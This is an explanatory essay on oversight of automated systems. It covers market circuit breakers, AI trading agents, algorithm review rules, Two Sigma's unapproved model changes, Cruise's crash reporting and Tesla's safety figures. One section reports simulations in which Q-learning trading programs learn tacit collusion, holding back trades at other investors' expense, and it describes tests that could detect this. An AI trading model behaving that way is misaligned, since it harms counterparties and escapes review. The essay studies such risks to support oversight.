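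Meanwhile, buyers were leaving. Many firms had automatic pauses that stopped their programs when prices moved strangely. According to the report's lessons, reprinted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but a crisis can develop if many withdraw together. By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

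At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, the software pauses trading when a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about 0.6% at the time. Stop orders sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. During the pause, firms could enter, change and cancel orders, but nothing traded. The exchange then held an auction to find a single reopening price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and the E-mini soon began to rise.

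The steep part of the fall had taken about four and a half minutes, roughly a third of the time Citigroup's mistaken sales would run in 2022. Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the futures had turned. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Some orders were filled at stub quotes, unrealistic prices that dealers posted only because they had to quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where they had started. Exchanges later cancelled trades beyond that 60% threshold, so a sale at half price still stood.

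### The argument over the cause

Economists have published at least three papers called *The Flash Crash*, and they don't agree on what mattered most.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed, while slower market makers did. The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. These findings fit the official account well but don't independently confirm it, because the official report drew on an early version of the paper and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

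In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading others with orders one intends to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the complete order book, millisecond by millisecond. They found a large surplus of sell orders consistent with his, but it was far from the market price, and surpluses that far away had little or no relationship with later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash and find the official explanation sufficient, though they can't rule out that some firm's algorithm tracked those distant orders and reacted to them. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing later in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish what effect his orders had on the market.

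*The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, presents what they call suggestive evidence that a link between markets failed first. Normally, when the E-mini is cheaper than SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, traders buy the E-mini and sell SPY. This gives a seller in Chicago access to buyers in New York. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that this trading broke down just before the crash, and that the E-mini at one point cost over 1% less than SPY. He estimates that the large seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and says the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

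The papers also leave doubt about whether the pause ended the fall. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the five-second pause, so either the pause or the labels could have reassured traders, or the pause could have been necessary but not enough. The official report credits the pause and says late data were probably not the main cause. We can't tell from a single event which explanation is right, so the flash crash is weaker evidence for halts than the usual account suggests.

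### Price bands and market-wide halts

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the market didn't reach. That June, the SEC approved a trial that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The bad trades that triggered a pause still went through. The system that replaced the trial, limit up–limit down, blocks trades outside a moving price band.

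| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, large companies' shares above $3 | 5% either side of the recent average price | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays stuck at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Price band, most other shares above $3 | 10% either side | The same |
| Market-wide, Level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
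| Market-wide, Level 2 | 13% | The same |
| Market-wide, Level 3 | 20% | Trading ends for the day |

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes, so the band runs from $95 to $105. A faulty program then sends an order to sell 500,000 shares at any price. The order can use up the buy orders down to $95, but it cannot trade below that. If unsold shares remain on offer at $95, trading continues only if buyers take them or the seller cancels within 15 seconds. Otherwise the company's home exchange pauses trading in the shares everywhere for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

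The timer addresses a drawback of using price limits alone. In the simulated market of *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), limits and halts contained a fall about equally well when their settings matched. With a limit, however, unfilled sell orders piled up near the lower limit and kept the price from recovering.

Because the band follows the average, it limits sudden moves but not slow ones. A share that falls by 0.5% a minute stays within a few per cent of its recent average, and so inside the band, even as it loses about a quarter of its value in an hour. This is intentional, because bad news should be able to lower a price. If the whole market fell at that rate, the Level 1 halt would begin after about 15 minutes. If the S&P 500 had closed at 6,000 the day before, the three market-wide thresholds would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

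Under today's rules, the crash of May 2010 would have triggered a Level 1 halt partway down. The price bands would also have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture.

### August 2015 and March 2020

The price bands had their first hard test on the morning of 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a plunge in China. The bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses that day in about 470 shares and funds, mostly exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. The index never reached the 7% threshold.

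Dealers normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by trading one against the other. That morning, many of the underlying shares had not opened or were paused, so dealers could not reliably value the funds or protect themselves against losses on them. Many quoted very low prices or did not quote at all. One of the largest funds tracking the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter while the index was down roughly 5%. Each pause followed the rules, but together they made everything else harder to price, much as the firms' private pauses had in 2010. Exchanges have since changed the reopening procedure so that other venues wait for the home exchange's auction.

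The market-wide halts in their current form were first triggered in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading stopped four times that month, each time at Level 1.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On two of the four days the market closed well below the level at which it had halted. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because companies were worth less in March 2020 than they had been a month earlier. In 2010, by contrast, no news explained the drop and prices had good reason to recover. A fairer test is whether trading stayed orderly after each halt, and it did, in the sense that the index never reached Level 2. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm.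 But its members helped run the system they were judging, and we can't know what would have happened on 16 March without the halt.

### Selling ahead of the halt

Critics of circuit breakers argue that a known threshold can draw the price towards it. Suppose the index is down 6.5% and a fund needs cash by the end of the day. It would rather sell gradually over the afternoon, but a halt at 7% could stop it from selling in time, so it sells everything now. If enough funds do the same, their selling triggers the halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this theory, called the magnet effect, and *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) claims to confirm it. The paper found that the longer a Chinese share went without buyers or sellers, the larger its queue of sell orders grew. But this queue grew after buyers had disappeared, so it doesn't show that investors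 rushed to sell before the limit, and frightened investors would produce such a queue even if there were no limit.

The most striking evidence for the theory came from China's market-wide circuit breaker. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January, the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities dropped the rule after four trading days. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The American levels are 6 percentage points apart, which leaves more room for buyers to return.

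Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *Critical Market Crashes*, a 2003 review by the physicist Didier Sornette, notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in the 1987 crash and also some of the largest cumulative losses. This is a reason not to treat halts as a reliable cure, but it doesn't show that halts deepened the losses, because the markets differed in many other ways.

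The magnet effect is plausible and probably depends on how the halt is designed. The halts of March 2020 offer little evidence either way, because the first three came within minutes of the opening, and on 16 March traders had no time to rush to sell before the halt.

### What people can do while trading stops

The trader in the earlier example took 47.5 seconds to stop a looping program, while the position kept growing. A five-minute pause gives that trader more than six times as long, and the position cannot grow because trading has stopped. In terms of the time budget, a halt delays the harm but does not make people respond faster.

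Five seconds is too short for this. In 2010, the pause mostly gave programs time to reset and new buy orders time to collect. During a 15-minute halt, staff can check whether a price reflects news or a fault and decide whether to restart programs that have switched themselves off. Brokers can phone clients for new instructions or more margin, the money clients deposit against possible losses. Sornette reports this as the main argument for halts. Buyers who would never buy while a price is falling can enter an order for the reopening auction, where everyone gets the same price. At the ten funds, someone could find out that the news was minor and cancel the next sale.

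None of this is certain to happen. Citigroup's covering desk had several minutes and still didn't find the bank's own orders, and a halt would not have shown it where to look. A halt also stops people who have to sell from selling, and while it lasts nobody knows what a share is worth. It makes sense to keep halts rare.

### How far AI agents trade

The programs in 2010 followed fixed rules, even though they interacted badly. An AI agent can plan a series of steps and carry them out by itself, so a firm may not know in advance what it will do. For now, few firms let such agents trade. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, concluded that AI has become more embedded in trading processes but does not yet operate autonomously where firms deal with the market (cited in Lambert, *AI in Markets*, 2026).

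Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, cites a much higher figure from a Cambridge survey, in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. That figure covers every kind of work in finance, so there could still be very little autonomous trading.

Regulators worry mainly about herding, in which many traders do the same thing at the same time. Agents could herd by copying each other or because they are alike. Suppose ten firms each use an agent that has a 5% chance of mistaking a false news report for a true one and selling. If the agents err independently, all ten will sell about once in ten trillion false reports. If the agents are built on the same model and always err together, all ten will sell once in twenty. Each firm's own tests show a 5% error rate in both cases, so no firm can discover the difference by itself. One such false report came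 in 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House, and share prices plunged briefly.

Experiments suggest that language models are not especially prone to copying others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) used them to repeat classic laboratory studies of herding, in which investors have some private information and can also see what the market is doing. The models relied on their private information more than people did, which could mean fewer bubbles. But when explicitly guided to maximise profit, they could be induced to follow the crowd where that was profitable. A trading firm would presumably give its agent that goal. The classic set-up also reveals little about agents that share the same flaws, because it gives investors different information and studies how they use it.

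### The Bank of England's position

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubts that firms can realistically keep a human in the loop for everything an agent does. Her doubt is reasonable, because a trader could not properly approve even 400 child orders an hour, and an agent could generate far more. Her claim is only about approving every action, so it still allows for people to set limits, watch totals and decide what happens during a halt.

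She wants authorities to ask whether the whole system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. The Bank is working on this with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents based on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. BIS says the researchers plan to compare them with simpler rule-based agents, find out what makes their decisions correlate, put them under stress and test interventions. The project was still under way in June. In a simulation, researchers can vary one feature of an agent at a time, which is impossible in a real market. But the results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones firms eventually use, which firms have commercial reasons to keep secret.

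Breeden said the work could also explore whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised this as a research question, so the headline on Seers's report, that Breeden is signalling new rules, goes a little further than the speech. Such guardrails would be a substantial change for Britain, where exchanges pause trading in individual shares but have no equivalent of the American halt on the whole index.

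### Whether existing rules suffice

Seers reports that the Bank insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough to deal with AI risks. There is a good case for that view, because trading rules apply whatever wrote the order. When the lower band is $95, an exchange will block a sale at $94 whether a person, a fixed program or a language model sent it, and the sending firm is responsible for the order in each case. Special rules for AI would also require a definition of AI that outlasts the technology. As recently as 1 April 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that firms were not yet using agentic tools in ways that threatened the system, though it warned that the risk could rise rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

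That case is strong for agents that do research and much weaker for agents that trade. Supervisors who examine one firm at a time will miss an error that ten firms share, and a price band acts only after the selling has begun. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, warns in *Public summary AI in capital markets* that models reacting to one another could destabilise markets without anyone intending harm. In *AI in capital markets*, it calls for reassessing whether market infrastructure still suits increasingly autonomous models. Regulators could start without new law by asking firms which underlying models their trading systems depend on. If most of the market used the same two or three, regulators could no longer assume that firms make their mistakes separately.

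The design of a new guardrail matters more than whether it mentions AI. Exchanges can trigger a halt based on prices without knowing what caused the fall, and the halt stops buyers and sellers together. A switch that removed only AI agents would require exchanges to identify those agents' orders. It would also remove the agents that were buying, and in May 2010 the price collapsed when the buyers' programs withdrew.

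## Testing and review before and after live use

A market halt gives traders a few minutes to think, while people who examine a program before its release or check its record afterwards can take days or weeks. Knight, for example, had several days to have a second person compare its eight servers. Reviewers don't have to react quickly or stay alert for hours, but they depend on tests, documents and whatever the system's makers tell them.

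### A trading program from first test to yearly review

Review starts with an inventory of the systems a firm uses, including what each is for and who owns it, because nobody can review or withdraw a program they don't know about.

The European Commission's RTS 6, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, sets duties for each stage of a trading program's life. A firm that writes a program to quote prices for French shares, for example, must test it in an environment separate from its live systems, to check that it does nothing unintended and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm may use an exchange's or a supplier's test environment, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. It must also run a conformance test, which checks that the program reads the exchange's data correctly and interacts as intended with the software that matches buyers and sellers. This test is narrow,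 so a program could pass it and still lose money quickly.

Before releasing a trading program, the firm limits the program's orders and positions, how many different shares it may trade, and how many exchanges it may use. A person designated by senior management must authorise the release.

A designated person must review each material change before it is made, in more depth if the change is large. The firm records what changed and when, who changed it and who approved it, and tells its traders, compliance staff and risk staff about the change. The European Commission requires the risk function to write a yearly validation report on the firm's algorithms and how the firm governs them. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. Senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any weaknesses found in the validation.

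Whether a change is reviewed can depend on whether it counts as "material". Reusing an old setting looked like a small change at Knight Capital. If the developer who wants a change also decides that it is too minor to review, the reviewer may never hear of it.

Many firms begin with a pilot, in which the program trades in small amounts. A pilot limits what a fault can cost but often won't reveal a rare one. If a fault appears at random once in 10,000 orders, a pilot of 1,000 orders has only about a 10% chance of triggering it. The firm would need about 30,000 orders for a 95% chance.

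### What the FCA found at ten firms

For its August 2025 review of firms that trade with their own money, the FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested more data and met firms to discuss particular areas. It found better self-assessments than in its previous review in 2018, although some firms had skipped parts of RTS 6 entirely, including the training of compliance staff.

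Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work. In some firms they knew the technology very well and, before a release, questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market. In others they knew too little to challenge trading behaviour effectively, and took less part in important decisions about algorithms. Some also poorly understood the firm's controls on orders and trades.

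This is nominal oversight, even though nobody is bored or short of time. A compliance officer may have the authority to refuse a release, but that authority is of little use if they can't tell a harmless change from a dangerous one. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the officer has causal power without epistemic access. More time to read the documents would not help much, so the firm has to train the officer or hire someone who can follow the developers' explanation.

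Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the product.

The quality of simulation also varied. Some firms replayed past market crises and quickly added new ones as they happened, while others tested too narrow a range of conditions. Some firms focused on testing whether an algorithm worked and relied mainly on surveillance after trading to detect potential market abuse. At some firms, a few people handled a large volume of surveillance alerts.

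The FCA was more positive about how firms released algorithms. Firms introduced them slowly, and some closely examined small pilot trades. Many fully reviewed an algorithm before using it in a new market, even if it had run for years elsewhere. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, even minor ones, and some searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. Both practices reduce the risk that a change escapes review because a developer labelled it immaterial.

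The published review names no firms and mostly reports findings for "some" or "many" of them, so it can't show how common poor technical knowledge is across the industry. It also doesn't connect any weakness to a loss. The FCA said in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request the following month, that it had required attestations from two of the firms. These are formal assurances that a firm is making the necessary improvements. The FCA had made no further data requests since finishing the review. A month is too short to judge the follow-up, but seven years passed between the two reviews, so a firm's own staff have to find most problems.

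### Two Sigma's unlocked models

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses computer models to trade. According to the SEC, its staff knew by March 2019 that many people could change the stored settings of its live models without approval, but the firm did not address the weakness until August 2023. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

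In the meantime, an employee allegedly exploited this weakness. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) accuses Jian Wu, who has since left Two Sigma, of secretly changing at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had told the firm that the models produced original forecasts, but his changes allegedly made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models and earned him millions of dollars in extra pay. The changes also allegedly led the firm to make unintended trades, which cost some clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid those clients.

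Prosecutors have also charged Wu. The Justice Department (2025) stresses that its charges are only allegations. He was a fugitive in September 2025, according to Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

The alleged changes began more than two and a half years after staff recognised the weakness. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* quotes the SEC's acting head of enforcement as saying, "Doing nothing for years is not the answer." Two Sigma replied that it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and promptly compensated clients, which is to its credit but doesn't explain the delay.

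A rule that changes need approval is weak if the software accepts unapproved changes. The obvious fix was to have the software block each change until a second person approved it. A reviewer could also have caught the alleged scheme without checking who had changed what, by comparing the forecasts of each supposedly original model with those of the firm's other models.

A firm can easily leave a known weakness unfixed, because fixing it takes developers away from work that earns money and nothing bad happens until someone exploits it. RTS 6 requires firms to fix the deficiencies identified in their yearly report but sets no deadline. Each entry on a list of known weaknesses should therefore have an owner and a due date, and someone outside the owner's team should ask about it when the date passes.

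### Programs that learn to hold back

In all these cases a person wrote the faulty code or made the bad change, but a program that learns from experience can acquire harmful behaviour that nobody programmed. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied this in a simulated market.

In each round, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and a third group ignores news and trades on whether the price looks low or high by long-run standards. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. If the informed traders all buy heavily on good news, the price jumps towards the true value and leaves them little profit. They earn more as a group if they all hold back, because the price stays below the true value. But each could earn even more in that round by buying heavily while the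 others hold back, which normally makes such restraint hard to maintain.

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps an estimate of how much every possible trade is worth in every situation it can recognise, and updates the estimate after using that trade:

**new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + discounted value of the best next trade).**

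The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight a program gives its latest experience. A program usually picks the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, with random picks becoming less common over time. The programs can't communicate with or identify one another. Each program's only inputs are the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price.

The programs still learned to hold back, and earned more than they would have if they had competed. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened.

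When there is little noise and the third group is large, the last price is a fairly good indicator of whether all the programs held back. The programs learn to hold back after a moderate price move and to trade heavily after a big one. If one program doesn't hold back, it moves the price, sets off a period of heavy trading and loses the extra profit it would have made. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and human cartels can work the same way.

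When there is a lot of noise, the price reveals too little for that, but the programs still hold back because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose holding back reliably earns 8, while trading heavily earns 10 on average, with luck adding or subtracting 40. If α is 0.1 and future rounds are ignored, an unlucky heavy trade, which loses 30, lowers the estimate for trading heavily from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. That is below 8, so the program stops trading heavily and rarely gets the chance to correct the estimate. After a lucky trade, the estimate rises to 14, but the program keeps trading heavily and ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Dou and colleagues call this bias "artificial stupidity".

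Either way, prices carry less information and other people find it harder to trade at a fair price. But Dou and Goldstein explain in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* that the profits come mainly from the third group of investors when noise is low, and from the noise traders when it is high.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the paper by Dou and colleagues says there was none. He has a point about the word, since Dou and colleagues accept that an influential earlier study of pricing algorithms might not count the learning bias as collusion. But an investor who gets a worse price loses the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. The lack of an agreement is also why the behaviour worries Dou and colleagues, since competition law mostly relies on evidence of communication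 or shared intent.

There is more reason to doubt that this happens in real markets, because the programs were simple and faced the same few rivals in a market whose basic conditions never changed. Dou and colleagues were also still revising the paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025. Related simulations have produced similar results, however. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites one by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices above the competitive level. These results justify testing for such behaviour, but they are not evidence that trading firms' programs already collude.

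### What a reviewer could detect

Reading the code would reveal very little, because each program contains only a rule for learning from its own profits. There are also no incriminating emails to find. Testing one program alone would not work either, because the behaviour depends on how several programs respond to one another.

A better test is to change one program's behavior and see how the others respond. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes experiments that force one seller's program to cut its price and check whether the others cut theirs in response and later return to high prices. In a simulated market, a reviewer could make one trading program buy heavily and see whether the others respond with a burst of heavy trading before holding back again.

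This would detect price triggers but probably miss the learning bias, which involves no retaliation. To detect the bias, the reviewer could make a trained program trade heavily for many rounds. If the program's estimate of what heavy trading earns keeps rising, as it would from 6 towards 10 in the example, the program had stopped using that strategy too soon.

Both tests work best with the programs that trade against each other, but each firm has only its own. A regulator could ask several firms for their programs, or at least for a list of each program's learning method and training data. Such lists would also help it spot the shared errors discussed earlier, a risk that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) also raises. Goldstein lists similar algorithms among the conditions that make collusion easier, though he says it can also arise without them. Firms that leave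 market abuse to surveillance after trading are unlikely to catch these problems, because the individual orders would look ordinary.

### Safety cases and staged release for cars

A company that wants to run driverless cars can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The overall claim might be that a car can safely carry passengers in one city at up to 50 km/h. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car stops for school buses, and each has its own tests and assumptions. A reviewer can challenge any step, and the argument should be reopened if an incident contradicts one. The main danger is that the company writes the case to persuade and leaves out situations it never thought of.

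Developers usually start in simulation and on closed tracks, move to public roads with a test driver, then remove the driver and gradually add cars, areas and hours. Each stage exposes more people to whatever faults remain, so developers should decide beforehand which results would make them stop or return to an earlier stage.

Mileage alone can't prove that a car rarely kills people. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the same arithmetic as for the pilot orders, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles (400 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. Waymo's cars have driven 127 million miles without a driver, about half that distance, so companies also count lesser injuries. New software weakens even this evidence, for the reason Koopman gave.

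In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in cars already on the road must recall them, which means reporting the defect to NHTSA and fixing it for free. The fix can be a software update, as in Waymo's school-bus recall. Because an update can spread a new mistake to a whole fleet within days, it makes sense to try it on a few cars first, unless the old fault is so dangerous that waiting is worse.

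### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at roughly 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

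A self-driving car normally reaches a minimal risk condition by pulling over. This was dangerous for the Cruise car because it did not register that someone was underneath it. A reviewer of Cruise's safety case might have found this danger by asking what happens if the car is wrong about what it has hit.

Cruise already knew about the dragging when its staff met officials from NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other agencies the next day. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to play the whole video rather than describe what happened. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the end clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging to them. The company's written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

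The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video in mid-October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. Cruise disputed the DMV's account of what the company had shown officials, but later admitted to prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

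The DMV had more power than most reviewers, since it could take every driverless Cruise car off California's roads in a day. It didn't use that power for three weeks, partly because it lacked one fact, and the cars kept driving with the same pullover routine. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them. The motive hardly matters for oversight, because an agency that relies on a company to describe its own crash can miss the worst part whether the company lies or keeps quiet.

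Regulators could require the complete recording as a file, from before the first impact until the car's final stop. They could also add a question to the report form about whether the car moved after the first impact, since the answer would be much harder to leave out than a detail in a free-text summary.

### What US companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, is the current rule on reporting crashes. It covers crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The order requires reports from manufacturers and companies that operate automated cars, but not from drivers.

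| What happened | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Other crash with damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Near miss or traffic violation without a crash | No report | No report |

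The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice includes press reports and lawsuits, even if the company hasn't verified them. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The previous version was stricter, requiring a first report within one day and an update on the tenth for crashes involving a death, hospital treatment or a pedestrian, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that companies no longer have to file a report every month or repeat one that another company has filed. Dropping duplicate reports does little harm, since duplicates make crashes harder to count. The longer deadline does real harm if a fault affects a whole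 fleet, though it could also give companies time to file more accurate reports. A short deadline doesn't guarantee a full account, since Cruise omitted the dragging under the stricter version.

The last row of the table is more worrying because the rule would not have required companies to report the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin or the robotaxis that delayed an ambulance in San Francisco. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents, but it has to learn of them from someone else.

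### The dispute over Tesla's figures

The rule also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so the public can't calculate a crash rate from the reported crashes. Tesla offers its own statistics. Its executives have claimed that a car using Full Self-Driving is ten times safer than a human driver, and Elon Musk has displayed a chart showing 85% fewer crashes.

In June 2026 Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Their letter, from Senator Markey's office (2026), draws heavily on a Reuters investigation. It mentions the severe crashes that Tesla never learns of, a gap described earlier, and objects that Tesla:

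- counts crashes with airbag deployments in its own cars, but compares them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away
- compares its cars with all American cars, which are much older on average
- counts a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of it, while NHTSA uses 30.

The mismatch between airbags and towing is the most serious of these. If two fleets are equally safe and airbags deploy in half of the crashes that end with a tow, counting airbag deployments in one fleet and tows in the other makes the first look twice as safe. Tesla could easily have avoided this, because federal data include a separate category for airbag deployments. The difference in age also favours Tesla, since newer cars of any make have better safety equipment.

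The five-second window probably matters less. At 108 km/h a car covers 150 metres in that time, and drivers who take over in an emergency usually do so less than five seconds before the crash. The shorter window would miss some crashes, such as one in which the car stops in a live lane, the driver takes over and a lorry hits it ten seconds later. NHTSA's longer window includes these, but also crashes that the automation had nothing to do with. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing the crash counts for both.

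The senators also complain that Tesla is the only company that routinely redacts details of its crashes. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was within its permitted conditions, and the written description. NHTSA still sees all three, but without them outsiders can't tell which software version was involved or how the crash happened. The Cruise case shows why it helps to have more than one party read these reports.

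According to the letter, NHTSA regards the rule as an early warning of defects and doesn't intend it for comparing companies. That is a fair defence, since a single unusual crash can reveal a defect without any mileage data, but the rule doesn't help a buyer check a claim that a car is ten times safer.

### What each regulator can see and compel

| | Trading regulators in Britain and the EU | NHTSA |
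|---|---|---|
| Before release | Can ask for a firm's algorithms, limits and tests | Doesn't approve cars before sale |
| Record of events | Exchanges keep a record of every order | Company files a report and holds the recordings |
| Total activity | Known from exchange records | Mileage only if the agency asks |
| Main powers | Demand information, restrict business, impose fines | Demand information, seek recalls, impose penalties |

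Exchanges record orders as they arrive, so a trading firm can't leave some of them out when it explains what went wrong. This gives trading regulators a big advantage over road regulators, because after a car crash the company often holds the only complete recording. But road regulators can get help from witnesses, police and hospitals, whereas bystanders don't notice when a trading program holds back from trading.

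Regulators of self-driving cars and of automated trading cannot easily see why a system acted as it did. Exchange records would show the trades that Two Sigma's altered models produced, but not that anyone had altered the models. To detect the change, a regulator needs the firm's change records and staff of its own who can understand them.

NHTSA could easily get some of the information it lacks, because it already has the legal power to demand it by general order. The senators want the agency to add miles driven, the number of cars, and incidents such as blocked ambulances to the crash reports. Tesla must already know how far its cars drive with the system on, because it uses that figure in its safety claims.

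## Who answers when supervision fails

Cruise's car had no driver when it dragged a pedestrian, so the company had to answer for both the crash and its reports about the crash. Most cars with automation still have someone at the wheel, who is the easiest person to blame after a crash.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to accidents in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they could only partly control. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

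One of her examples is the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner into the Atlantic, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded badly. French investigators listed training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft.

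Elish traces part of the problem to certification. American regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though nobody has certified that a person can do the job in that time. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be judged to have malfunctioned.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the software. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a well-publicised accident. They also depend on the operator's position, since people rarely blame someone who could not have known that anything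 was wrong.

She studies how the American public assigns blame, but she does not address legal liability. Court cases therefore test the broader claim that the law treats operators the same way.

### The guilty plea after Tempe

Within days of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he could not rule out charges against the operator. The local prosecutor's office had a conflict of interest, so the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County took the case. In March 2019 she wrote that she had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but she gave almost no reasons.

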